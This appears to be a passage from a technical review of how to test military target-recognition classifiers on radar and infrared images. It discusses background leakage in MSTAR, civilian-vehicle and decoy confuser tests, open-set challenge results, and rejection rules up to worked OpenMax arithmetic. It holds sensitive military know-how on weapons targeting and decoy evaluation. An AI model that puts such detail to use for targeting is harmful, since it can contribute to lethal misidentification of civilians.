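All three unknowns in the split therefore appear to come from Huntsville, and at least six of the seven known types from Eglin. The seventh, the BTR60, is harder to place from its chip counts. It has 256 chips at 17°, which matches neither group, but its 195 chips at 15° match the Huntsville vehicles. Anyone with the data can settle the question by checking the folder names.

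The likely effect on the score depends on where the BTR60 images were collected. If they come from Eglin, the training data contain no Huntsville ground, and the unfamiliar background could help the classifier reject all three unknowns. The measured rejection rate would then be too high, because in use a tank and an unlisted truck may stand in the same field. If the BTR60 images come from Huntsville, the classifier may learn to associate Huntsville ground with the BTR60 and misclassify the unknowns as BTR60s, which would make the measured rate too low.

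Xiao and colleagues plotted the features of their baseline network and found that the unknowns overlapped with two known types, the BTR60 and the 2S1. The overlap with the BTR60 could mean that the network had learned to recognize Huntsville ground, but the BTR60 also looks like the BTR70. The overlap with the 2S1, which comes from Eglin, shows that any difference in background did not separate the unknowns from every Eglin vehicle.

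Wise and colleagues assumed that the collection an image came from made no significant difference, and ignored it when they divided the data. Yet they told users not to exploit the site, time or position recorded in the file headers. Much of the same information may be available from the pixels.

### How much the background gives away

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicle from every MSTAR chip by setting the central 96 × 96 pixels to zero, which left a frame of background 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, against 10% by chance. With full chips it reached 99.1%. A second network, pretrained on radar images instead of photographs, also reached 99.1% on full chips and scored 79.2% on the frames.

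The two collection sites can explain only a small part of this. If the background revealed only the site, the best strategy would be to guess the most common type at each one. These are the BMP2, with 587 of the 3,203 test chips, and any of several Eglin types with 274, so the accuracy would be (587 + 274) / 3,203, or 27%. To reach 73%, the network must have used differences in background between vehicles at the same site. Each vehicle may have stood on its own patch of ground, but Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the effect are not public.

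A network that can use the background may not do so when the vehicle is visible. Shaya's network reached 98.5% accuracy with the background removed, so it didn't need the background to identify vehicles. But in an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarizes, removing the clutter from the test chips cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, though the blanked pixels themselves may have caused part of the drop. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) also reports that networks use the texture of the clutter. It attributes this partly to the brightness of vehicles relative to their background, which follows a similar pattern in training and test chips. Randomly varying this relative brightness made networks use the clutter less, but large networks still overfitted to it.

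These experiments measured how well networks name known types, so the effect of MSTAR backgrounds on the rejection of unknown types is still an inference. A tester can check it by using Shaya's masks to blank out the vehicles in both known and unknown chips, retraining the classifier on the blanked chips and calculating AUROC with the usual rejection score. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that this method gets little help from the background. An AUROC of 0.8 would mean that the background alone separates known from unknown chips quite well, which makes the result on full chips suspect. Repeating the test with only the vehicles visible would show how much performance remains without the background.

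The T72 allows a second check because it is the only type with vehicles from both sites, apparently three from Huntsville and eight from Eglin. When the T72 is the unknown and the known types come from Eglin, the classifier should reject both groups of tanks about equally often if the site makes no difference. In that case, the probability that the three Huntsville tanks have the three highest rejection rates is only 1 in 165. Such a result would strongly suggest that the ground is responsible, but it would not prove it, because the Eglin tanks also include different versions of the T72, several with fuel drums and one with reactive armour.

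### From held-out vehicles to random noise

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, tested the same classifiers against unknowns that ranged from real MSTAR vehicles to random noise. The classifiers used a network that had learned general image features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips, 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR vehicles. Inkawhich trained a small classifier on top of this network with at most 25 labelled chips of each known type. In each run, seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types were chosen at random as known, and the other three were unknown. Inkawhich divided the raw scores by 100 before applying softmax and used the highest output as the rejection score. The results are averages over 250 runs.

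Inkawhich trained two versions of the small classifier. The basic version was trained only on the labelled chips. The second was also trained to spread its confidence evenly over the seven types when given an unlabelled chip, a technique called outlier exposure. The table gives AUROC with 25 labelled chips per type.

| Unknown objects | Basic training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR types | 0.817 | 0.840 |
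| Simulated vehicles, "roads" background | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 0.612 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles, "grass" background | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |

With outlier exposure, the held-out vehicles are the hardest to detect and noise is the easiest, as one would expect. The basic classifier does best on the held-out vehicles and far worse than chance on noise and digits. Its AUROC of 0.213 on noise means that in 79% of random pairs of a noise image and a real chip of a known vehicle, it scored the noise as more like a target. Accuracy on known types does not reveal this weakness. In a separate test with all ten types, the basic classifier reached 90.6% and the one with outlier exposure reached 89.3%.

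So a tester can't assume that a classifier which rejects similar vehicles will also reject very different objects. The reverse isn't safe to assume either. With five labelled chips per type, the classifier with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.995 on noise and 0.959 on simulated vehicles with the "roads" background, but only 0.672 on held-out MSTAR types. More labelled chips helped mainly with the held-out types, whose AUROC rose from 0.560 with one chip per type to 0.840 with 25.

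The three sets of simulated vehicles imitate MSTAR's imaging conditions, each with a different background. The vehicles on grass were the hardest to detect for both versions of the classifier and all five amounts of training data. According to Shaya, the MSTAR vehicles also stood in a grass field. An unknown vehicle is therefore probably easier to reject on unfamiliar ground, although simulated chips may differ from real ones in other ways too.

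The 0.840 score for held-out types is less affected by the site problem than a score from the seven-type split, because only one of the 120 possible draws holds out exactly the BMP2, the BTR70 and the T72. But it averages over easy and hard draws. A draw that holds out the T72 and keeps the T62 as a known type may well score much lower than one that holds out the bulldozer and the truck. The simulated sets are also easier than necessary, because Inkawhich removed the simulated tanks and bulldozers to avoid confusion with known types. A simulated tank of an unlisted model would have been a useful hard case.

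### Choosing a set of unknowns

The user's target list should determine which objects count as unknown. If the user wants reports of combat vehicles only, the bulldozer and the truck belong among the unknowns, as in AdaptSAPS. If the system must also name the model of tank, the test needs unlisted tanks as well. It is best to report results for the two groups separately, because the first group shows whether the system mistakes non-targets for targets, and the second shows whether it gives military vehicles the wrong name.

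A vehicle type held out as an unknown has to be excluded from training completely. If the T72 is held out, all eleven T72s must be removed from both the labelled chips and the unlabelled images used for pretraining.

The unknowns should cover several degrees of similarity to the targets. For a classifier that knows the T72, the T62 is a close unknown, the D7 has tracks but no turret, the ZIL131 has wheels, and SLICY is not a vehicle. The tester should choose on these physical grounds before seeing any scores, because a set picked for its scores with one classifier will be unfairly hard or easy for that classifier. Visual similarity only roughly predicts which vehicles a classifier will confuse. In the SAIP test, the small HMMWV was mistaken for armour far more often than the M35 truck was. Noise and digits are worth including to check for gross failures like that of Inkawhich's basic classifier,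 but rejecting them is very weak evidence that a classifier will reject unknown trucks.

Known and unknown chips should also come from the same site and the same depression angles, which the Eglin vehicles in MSTAR make possible. A tester could train on the 2S1, the BRDM2, the ZSU23/4 and some of the eight Eglin T72s, and use the T62, the D7, the ZIL131 and SLICY as unknowns, all at 15° or 17°. The tester could then use the remaining Eglin T72s to check whether the classifier wrongly rejects new versions of a known tank. The masking check would still be necessary, because backgrounds differ even within a site. There would also be no matching clutter, because all the public background scenes come from Collection 1.

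Shaya's work on a newer set of civilian vehicles shows why the angle matters. One network learned 40 types, 30 from chips at both 15° and 60° and ten from chips at 15° only. When Shaya tested it on 60° chips of those ten types, it assigned 89.5% of them to one of the other 30 types. It identified only 9.0% correctly, compared with 22.4% when no type had training chips at 60°. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to associate the look of a 60° image with the types it had seen at that angle.

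In an open-set test, a mismatch in angle could produce the opposite error. If the known vehicles appear only at familiar angles and the unknown ones at a new angle, a method that rejects anything unfamiliar will appear to work very well. Inkawhich found that known vehicles at 30° received rejection scores much like those of held-out types, so a threshold strict enough to reject the unknown vehicles would also have rejected most of the known ones at that angle. Testers who expect steep views in use should therefore also test known targets at steep angles and count how many the classifier rejects.

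## Civilian vehicles and decoys as test cases

MSTAR represents civilian vehicles with only one bulldozer and one truck, and it has no decoys. Testers should fill these gaps with separate tests for civilian vehicles and decoys, because a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

Civilian vehicles are numerous and varied, so a test needs many types. The difficult ones share a chassis or an outline with a military vehicle. If an army and a haulage firm use the same model of truck, an image chip may not show which of them owns the truck. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether that model counts as a target.

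Most rejection rules reject targets that look unfamiliar, so they work poorly against decoys, which are built to look familiar. Suppose the rejection scores of real tanks follow a normal distribution and the threshold accepts 95% of them. Suppose the scores of civilian vehicles and decoys have the same spread, but average three standard deviations below the tanks for civilian vehicles and one for decoys. The classifier then accepts about 9% of the civilian vehicles and 74% of the decoys. If the test set holds 90 civilian vehicles and 10 decoys, the pooled Pfa is about 15%, which is too high for the civilian vehicles and far too low for the decoys.

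A stricter threshold helps little in this example. Lowering the acceptance of decoys to 9% would also lower Pd to 36%. These numbers are invented, but in the extreme case where decoys score exactly as real targets do, Pfa on decoys always equals Pd, whatever the threshold.

### Civilian vehicles in radar data

The largest public set of radar vehicle images is now a civilian one. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 vehicle types that a drone-borne radar imaged in China, in five scenes (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil) and at depression angles from 15° to 60°. Shaya counts 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles among them. The advertised total of 194,324 images includes two versions of the same data in different coordinates, so a tester who uses one version has about 97,000 images.

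Liu and colleagues define seven benchmark settings, none of which contains an unknown vehicle type. One setting adds the ten MSTAR vehicles to the 40 civilian types as known classes. In that setting, the best of ten networks classified 85.2% of the test chips correctly. A car mistaken for a tank lowers overall accuracy as much as a car mistaken for another car, so the false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles can't be calculated from this figure.

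If a classifier is trained on MSTAR and tested with ATRNet-STAR vehicles as confusers, differences between the datasets can be mistaken for differences between the vehicles. ATRNet-STAR has finer resolution (0.12 to 0.15 m against 0.3 m), off-centre vehicles and more varied ground. A classifier could reject every car because the image is sharper, and a near-perfect AUROC would then show only that it can distinguish the two radars. Coarsening and re-centring the chips removes some of these differences, but the sensor, ground and processing still won't match. Adding a handful of military vehicles imaged by the same drone would make ATRNet-STAR far more useful for this purpose.

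A test within ATRNet-STAR avoids the problem. The tester could treat some of the trucks as targets and hold out other types as unknowns. All 40 types appear in the city, factory and sandstone scenes, so known and unknown vehicles can share the same surroundings. The background is still a concern, because Shaya's network classified 63.3% of the vehicles correctly after they had been blanked out of the images, against 2.5% by chance. This test therefore also needs the masking check suggested for MSTAR.

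New scenes create a different difficulty. When Shaya trained on the two simple scenes and tested on the other three, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Known vehicles in a new scene evidently look very different to the network, and a rule that rejects unfamiliar chips would probably reject many of them. Even a careful test of this kind compares rejection methods only on civilian vehicles, so it can't measure how often a tank classifier accepts a car.

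Two older sets also contain civilian vehicles. *Gotcha*, a US Air Force collection, shows vehicles from all sides at 9.6 GHz, the frequency of the SAIP data. *Pseudo-Zernike Based Multi-Pass Automatic Target Recognition From Multi-Channel SAR* (2014) uses nine of them: six sedans, an SUV, a tractor and a forklift, each with 90 views at each of eight radar heights. *CV Domes* contains ten simulated civilian types. Liu and colleagues consider both sets less convenient than MSTAR because users have to form the images from raw echoes. This helps in a confuser test, however, because the tester can choose a resolution that matches the target images.

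### Civilian and military vehicles in front of one infrared camera

In the DSIAC set, unlike the radar sets, the same sensors recorded both civilian and military vehicles. The US Army's night-vision laboratory filmed it in 2006. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) lists ten targets. Two are civilian, a pickup and a "sport vehicle", and the others are a D20 artillery piece and seven military vehicles, including the T72, the BMP2 and the BTR70. The cameras filmed them at distances of 1 to 5 km, in 189 infrared and 97 visible-light sequences of 1,800 frames each.

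That makes more than half a million frames, but they show very few civilian vehicles. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) lists one pickup and one SUV. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so a tester should keep each sequence entirely in either the training set or the test set. Several papers call the dataset public, but according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) it is open only to researchers in NATO countries.

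A smaller set, FLIR ATR, has 461 pairs of images taken in two infrared bands. *FDCT* (2025) lists the set's seven classes as a pickup, the M2, the HMMWV, the M60A3 tank, the M35 truck, the M113 and "UNKNOWN". A classifier trained on all seven would learn "UNKNOWN" as one more known class, so its accuracy on that class would not show whether it can reject a new vehicle. The pickup is also a target class, which is reasonable only if the user is concerned about armed pickups.

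A dataset with both civilian and military vehicles can be used for a confuser test only if its labels distinguish the two. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested detectors on new military imagery but merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class. This was enough to test whether detectors trained on civilian images can find military vehicles, but a confuser test would need the original labels.

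### The DSIAC open-set experiment

Safaei and colleagues ran an early open-set test on these infrared and visible images. They used eight of the DSIAC classes: the pickup, sport vehicle, BTR70, BRDM2, BMP2, T72, ZSU23 and 2S3. For each of three splits, they randomly chose five classes as known and held out the other three. They trained and tested three times per split.

Their method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known class to an ordinary network. The network first picks the most likely class, say T72. The T72 classifier then scores how well the image fits that class, and the system rejects the image if the score is below 0.9. In training, each image is a positive example for its own class and a negative example only for the wrong class it most resembles. This keeps the many easy negatives from dominating training.

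The table compares this method's AUROC with that of the top softmax output of an ordinary network. The "combined" rows pool images from 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 m, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Images | Top softmax output | Added yes-or-no classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, 1,000 m | 0.961 ± 0.039 | 0.986 ± 0.013 |
| Visible, 3,000 m | 0.897 ± 0.058 | 0.920 ± 0.073 |
| Visible, combined | 0.947 ± 0.009 | 0.949 ± 0.014 |
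| Infrared, 1,000 m | 0.943 ± 0.009 | 0.963 ± 0.011 |
| Infrared, 3,000 m | 0.861 ± 0.071 | 0.875 ± 0.086 |
| Infrared, combined | 0.920 ± 0.012 | 0.929 ± 0.023 |

The gains on the combined images are 0.002 and 0.009, smaller than the standard deviations, though Safaei and colleagues describe the improvement as considerable. The new method did better on a second measure, accuracy over six answers (the five known classes and "unknown"), reaching 86.3% for visible light and 86.4% for infrared on the combined images, against 81.1% and 78.1% for softmax. But this accuracy depends on the threshold and combines naming known classes with rejecting unknown ones, so part of the gap may reflect a better choice of threshold.

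Distance had a larger effect than the choice of method. For both methods, AUROC in infrared fell by more than 0.08 between 1,000 and 3,000 m. The spread also grew several times over, possibly because some held-out vehicles become much harder to distinguish at long range than others. Confirming this would require results for each vehicle.

Safaei and colleagues don't name the held-out vehicles, so it is unclear whether any were civilian. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight classes, 20 hold out no civilian vehicle, 30 hold out one, and six hold out both. With three independent draws, the chance that at least one split held out a civilian vehicle is about 95%. But most of the unknowns were probably military, and in any split where the pickup wasn't held out, the classifier learned it as a target. The scores therefore show how well the methods reject unlisted vehicles in general, but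 they are weak evidence about civilian vehicles and include no Pfa for either civilian class.

Anyone with access to the data could get a direct answer by training on the six military vehicles, testing on the pickup and the sport vehicle, and reporting a separate Pfa for each at every distance. The result would still apply only to those two vehicles, because the data include just one example of each type.

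### Later tests on civilian radar images

The Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge, a contest that US Air Force researchers help to run, has since produced open-set scores on radar images of civilian traffic. Low, Nina and colleagues (2024) report the 2024 round in *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge*. The image chips come from aerial surveys of Dayton, Ohio. The ten known classes range from sedans and motorcycles to buses and articulated trucks, and 80% of the 455,635 training examples are sedans.

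The test set had 200 chips of each known class and 2,000 unknown chips, all from a class labelled "other". Teams submitted a name and a credibility score for every chip. The organizers ranked them by

score = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.25 × AUROC.

| Rank | Accuracy | AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 38.9% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 35.1% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 38.8% | 0.24 | 0.35 |
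| 5 | 10.4% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The first four teams identified known vehicles about equally well, but their AUROCs ranged from good to far worse than chance. The fourth team may have submitted its credibility scores the wrong way round. Reversing them would have given an AUROC of 0.76 and a total score of about 0.48, enough for second place.

The fifth result is stranger because the team separated known from unknown chips perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its classification accuracy was close to the 10% that guessing gives on ten equally common classes. The next three teams also had an AUROC of 1.00, with accuracies of 8% to 10%. A network that recognizes "other" vehicles but can't tell a bus from a motorcycle is probably using some cue besides the vehicle, such as a difference in how the organizers selected or prepared the two groups of chips. Low and colleagues outline only the top three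 teams' methods, so the cue remains a guess. A tester who sees this pattern should look for a flaw in the data before crediting the rejection method.

The winner's score of 0.83 also needs careful interpretation. The team ran its network on the unlabelled test chips, treated its labels for the high-scoring chips as correct, and used them for further training. The rules gave teams the chips in advance, but a classifier in the field has to process images of new vehicles without having trained on those images. By the definition used here, the unknowns were no longer strictly out-of-library for that classifier.

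Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues (2025) based the next round on the same design, as described in *4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge*. The winning entry, *CSRN* (2025), had an accuracy of 31.78% and a total score of 0.43. If the scoring weights were unchanged, its AUROC was about 0.77.

Some of the difficulty comes from the classes themselves. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026), which uses the same data, also reports results with sedans, SUVs, pickups and vans merged into one "light vehicle" class because their radar signatures are similar. This similarity matters much less for a military classifier, which can reject them all as non-targets without telling a van from a pickup. The classifier would have trouble if its target list included a light military vehicle of about the same size and shape, but the challenge can't test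 that because it has no military classes.

### Decoys

Armies have long used decoys against human observers. Finabel (2025), a European organization for cooperation between armies, cites the wooden "Quaker guns" of the American Civil War and the inflatable tanks and aircraft that the Allies used before D-Day in 1944. These episodes show that people can be deceived but provide no evidence about software. A report that a decoy drew fire in a present-day war would be little better evidence about a classifier unless it established that software made the identification and how many other decoys the same software rejected.

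An exercise in June 2026 came closer to a classifier test. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, published by the radar satellite company ICEYE, describes how the Danish Armed Forces tested decoys, including metal ones made to resemble real targets on radar, against the company's satellites. ICEYE presents the outcome as a success for its radar, but it doesn't state how many decoys there were, what share it identified, or how many real vehicles it mistook for decoys. It also doesn't separate its recognition software's decisions from those of human analysts. The account is the vendor's own, and it is mainly useful as evidence that armed forces now think it worth testing whether radar can tell decoys from real targets.

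ICEYE also says it gained data for refining its classification models. The decoys become in-library for any model that uses this data, so later tests of that model need different decoys.

There seems to be no published rate at which any target classifier rejects decoys. Armed forces and companies may well have measured it privately.

The nearest public measurements come from photographs of animals. The viceroy butterfly's resemblance to the monarch misled every classifier that Galil and colleagues tested. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* found that confident mistakes about look-alike unknowns persisted with stronger networks and with newer rejection scores. Neither study tested imitation tanks, and radar and infrared images carry different information from photographs. Still, the results suggest that a better general-purpose network may not solve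 the problem.

A decoy test needs real examples of the imitated vehicle, on the same ground and viewed from the same angles. A classifier that accepts only 20% of the decoys has done well if it accepts 95% of the real tanks beside them, but if it also accepts only 20% of the tanks, it is not telling the two apart. The tester should also count decoys accepted as the vehicle they imitate separately from those accepted as another vehicle, because both are false alarms but only the first kind shows that the imitation worked as intended.

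Test results should be reported separately for each type of sensor that the decoys were meant to deceive. ICEYE points out that an object that looks like a tank to the eye can look like something else on radar. Rejecting visual decoys in radar images is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can reject decoys meant for radar. ICEYE also says it can tell decoys from targets partly because it views them repeatedly from different angles. A test on single image chips may therefore underrate a system that combines several views, though it is still the right test for a classifier that uses only one.

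A tester who can't obtain decoys should report the decoy false-alarm rate as unmeasured. A low rate on vans and tractors is no substitute.

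## Rejection rules built from the known classes alone

Developers can build many rejection rules from images of the known classes alone. These rules require no confuser images, so every confuser stays out-of-library for a later test. Each rule computes a score for a chip and compares it with a threshold. Each also tends to accept a particular kind of wrong object, so a tester who knows the rule can include those objects in the test.

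### Open space risk

A classifier turns each chip into a list of numbers called features, so a chip is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The training chips fill only a small part of this space. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the region far from all training data open space, and they define open space risk as the risk of giving a known label to points there. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a tank and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space and S a large ball that contains both O and the training chips of tanks. Then

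open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Open space risk is the share of a classifier's accepted volume that lies far from any training chip. Scheirer and colleagues propose training the classifier to minimize the sum of this risk and a weighted error on the training data.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) has about the worst possible open space risk. It separates tanks from trucks with a flat boundary and labels everything on the tank side "tank", however far away. If the training chips fit in a ball of radius r, and S has radius R, the risk is roughly 1 − (r/R)^d for d features. With two features and R = 10r, the risk is already 0.99, and it approaches 1 as R grows.

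As a remedy, the same paper proposes the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second boundary parallel to the first and counts only the slab between them as "tank". The slab takes up a shrinking share of the ball as R grows, so Scheirer and colleagues treat its risk as zero. But the slab extends without limit parallel to its boundaries, so by the formula above nearly all of it is still open space. Mahdavi and Carvalho also conclude that the method fails to bound the space belonging to each class.

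Curved boundaries can solve this problem. An SVM with a radial basis function kernel gives a chip the score

g(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are training chips and the weights aᵢ are positive for tanks and negative for other vehicles. It accepts the chip as a tank if g(x) is above zero. Far from all the training chips the exponentials fade to zero and only b remains. If b is negative, the SVM rejects everything far enough away. If b is positive, it calls all of it a tank. A tester with access to the model can therefore check for unlimited acceptance by looking at the sign of b for each class.

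The later Weibull-calibrated SVM combines two SVMs and uses a statistical model of extreme values to convert their scores into probabilities. According to Xiao and colleagues, Scherreik and Rigling applied this method and another probabilistic open-set SVM to the MSTAR images.

Open space risk is useful for spotting rules with no outer limit, but it is a poor estimate of Pfa. Suppose a rule accepts a ball with a radius 10% larger than that of the training region. With 100 features, more than 99.99% of the ball's volume (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰) lies outside the training region. Almost any practical rule would score close to 1, whether or not real vehicles fall in the extra volume.

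### Template errors and likelihoods

The SAIP classifier at Lincoln Laboratory had a bounded acceptance region from the start. For a chip x of n pixels and a set of templates t, its match error was in essence

e(x) = the smallest value, over all templates, of (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²,

and it rejected the chip if e(x) exceeded a threshold. Each template accepts a ball of images around itself, and the classifier rejects any image outside all the balls.

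Limiting the accepted region did not stop the classifier from accepting three-quarters of the HMMWV images at 0.5 m resolution. The threshold has to be loose enough to accept real targets that differ from the templates, such as a second T72 with fuel drums or a tank at a heading between two templates, and this tolerance can also let in a different vehicle. The limit protects against objects unlike any target, but a HMMWV at coarse resolution evidently resembles one.

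A likelihood threshold replaces the match error with a probability model of each class, and rejects chips that are improbable under every model. In the simplest model, each pixel equals the template's pixel plus independent normal noise with the same variance σ². Then

ln p(x | t) = constant − n × (match error against t) / (2σ²),

so the likelihood threshold makes exactly the same decisions as a match-error threshold. More detailed models let the variance differ between pixels. Such a model can tolerate large changes in a metal plate that flashes at some angles, while still penalizing a small change at the edge of the shadow.

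Likelihood rules can also accept objects with too little detail. Suppose a model has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance of a real target from the class mean then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so hardly any real target has a value below 60. A chip exactly at the mean has a squared distance of zero and the highest likelihood, although no real target looks like that. An object with a weak, featureless return might fall close to the mean. Rejecting chips with unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch it.

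### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

Neural networks already produce one raw score per class, called a logit, and developers can build a rejection score from these without retraining. For logits z₁ to z_K, the common choices are

maximum softmax = max_k e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

maximum logit = max_k z_k

energy score = ln Σ_k e^(z_k).

A low value leads to rejection in each case. (Strictly, "energy" is the negative of the last quantity, so papers often describe known objects as having low energy.)

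In the invented softmax example earlier, a tank had logits of 12, 6 and 5 and a van had 2, −4 and −5. Both have a maximum softmax of 0.997, but their maximum logits are 12 and 2, and their energy scores are 12.003 and 2.003. A threshold of 7 on either the maximum logit or the energy score would accept the tank and reject the van. A chip with logits of 5.0, 4.9 and −3 has a maximum softmax of only 0.52, because two known classes fit it about equally well. Its maximum logit is 5.0 and its energy score is 5.6, and the ambiguity lowers neither of them.

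The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln K, where K is the number of known classes. For seven classes this limit is about 1.95, and the difference is much smaller when one class dominates. Requiring a chip to pass thresholds on both scores is therefore hardly safer than using a single threshold.

Both scores avoid the cancellation that hides weak evidence in softmax, but they do not reduce open space risk. In most networks each logit is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so it rises without limit as the features move in the direction that favors its class. If the features grow with the brightness of a chip, for example, a very bright building could score higher than every tank in the training set. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) cites "fooling" images as evidence of this weakness in photograph classifiers. These are artificial images that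 people cannot recognize but that a network assigns to a known class with near certainty.

### Distance to a class mean

A natural way to limit the accepted region is to measure how far a chip's features f(x) lie from the mean μ_k of each class. Plain distance treats every feature alike, although some vary much more than others among real targets. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary and how they vary together:

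D_k(x)² = (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k).

The system rejects the chip if the smallest D_k exceeds a threshold. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 among real tanks. A tank 6 units from the mean in the first feature has D = 2, which is unremarkable. A van only 2 units from the mean in the second feature has D = 4, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

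With 100 features, a class's covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries, while a typical MSTAR vehicle has between 200 and 300 training chips. Developers therefore often pool the classes and estimate a single matrix. The rejection rule then rejects too many genuine targets from a class with an unusually wide spread, and accepts objects whose features lie too far from a compact class.

A single mean can also describe a vehicle badly if its image changes with heading. If front views form one cluster of features and side views another, the mean falls between them, where there may be no real targets. An unknown vehicle that lands in this gap gets the best score of any chip. Bendale and Boult recognize the problem but expect one mean to suffice if the network has learned to recognize objects from any view. This is hard to achieve with radar, where a turn of a few degrees can rearrange the bright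 spots. Measuring the distance to the nearest training chips instead of the mean avoids the problem but requires storing those chips.

A threshold on Mahalanobis distance bounds the accepted region only in feature space. If the network gives two very different images the same features, their distances to each class are also the same, so the rule accepts both or rejects both.

### OpenMax, step by step

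Bendale and Boult's OpenMax combines the network's scores with distances from class means. It lowers a class's score when a chip lies far from that class's mean, and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class.

The preparation uses only training chips that the network classified correctly:

1. For each class, average the chips' score vectors to get the class mean.
2. Measure the distance from each chip to its own class mean, and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class.
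3. Fit a Weibull distribution to those largest distances.

The fitted curve gives the probability that a chip at distance d is an outlier for class k:

F_k(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_k) / λ_k)^κ_k) for d above τ_k, and 0 otherwise.

The three constants set where the curve starts, how wide it is and how sharply it rises. OpenMax uses the largest distances because they show where the class ends. The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain that if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, including the Weibull.

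When a new chip arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top α of them. The rank weight r_k is 1 for the highest class, (α − 1)/α for the next, and so on down to 1/α. With v_k as the original score and d_k as the distance to the class mean, the new scores are

revised score of class k = v_k × (1 − r_k F_k(d_k))

score of "unknown" = the sum of everything removed from the known classes.

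Softmax then turns all the scores, including the one for "unknown", into probabilities. The system rejects the chip if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a separate threshold. Implementing Bendale and Boult's algorithm as printed would preserve the scores of distant chips, because the printed weight is the reverse of what their explanation describes.

An invented classifier has mean score vectors of (12, 5, 4) for tank, (4, 11, 5) for carrier and (3, 4, 12) for howitzer. To keep the arithmetic short, all three Weibull constants are 2 for every class, and α is 3. A delivery van scores (9, 7, 3), and plain softmax gives tank a probability of 0.88.

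The van's distance from the tank mean is √(3² + 2² + 1²) = 3.74, so F = 1 − exp(−(1.74/2)²) = 0.53. It lies much further from the other two means, where F is practically 1. The revised scores are

tank: 9 × (1 − 1 × 0.53) = 4.2

carrier: 7 × (1 − 2/3 × 1.00) = 2.4 (with the unrounded F of 0.996)

howitzer: 3 × (1 − 1/3 × 1.00) = 2.0.

OpenMax subtracts 4.8, 4.6 and 1.0 from the known classes' scores and gives the total, 10.4, to "unknown", which then has the highest score by a wide margin. The table compares the van with a real tank and with a tank of an unlisted model.

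| Chip | Original scores | Distance to tank mean | Revised scores | "Unknown" score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tank | 11, 5, 4 | 1.0 | 11.0, 1.7, 2.7 | 4.7 | tank (0.998) |
| Delivery van | 9, 7, 3 | 3.7 | 4.2, 2.4, 2.0 | 10.4 | unknown (0.997) |
| Unlisted tank | 11.5, 6, 4 | 1.1 | 11.5, 2.0, 2.7 | 5.3 | tank (0.998) |

OpenMax corrects the mistake on the van but accepts the unlisted tank, because the tank's scores are close to those of an average known tank. Bendale and Boult acknowledge this weakness with the example of an unknown type of shark, which may not differ enough from a known shark for the distance test to reject it.

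They tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, made up of 50,000 from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from 360 unseen categories and 15,000 fooling images. It classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. OpenMax was especially good at rejecting fooling images, which were nearly a fifth of the test set, so the gain on ordinary unknown objects may well be smaller.

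Developers sometimes use unknown examples to tune OpenMax. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the number of distances, α and the final threshold by trying different values on training images and a sample of unknown ones. Any confusers used in this tuning are no longer out-of-library, so a tester should ask how the developer set these values.

### Two errors on radar images

*Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* (2022) identifies two errors that OpenMax can make on radar chips: rejecting a known target and failing to reject an unknown one. In *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022) trace some of these errors to the way OpenMax computes the "unknown" score.

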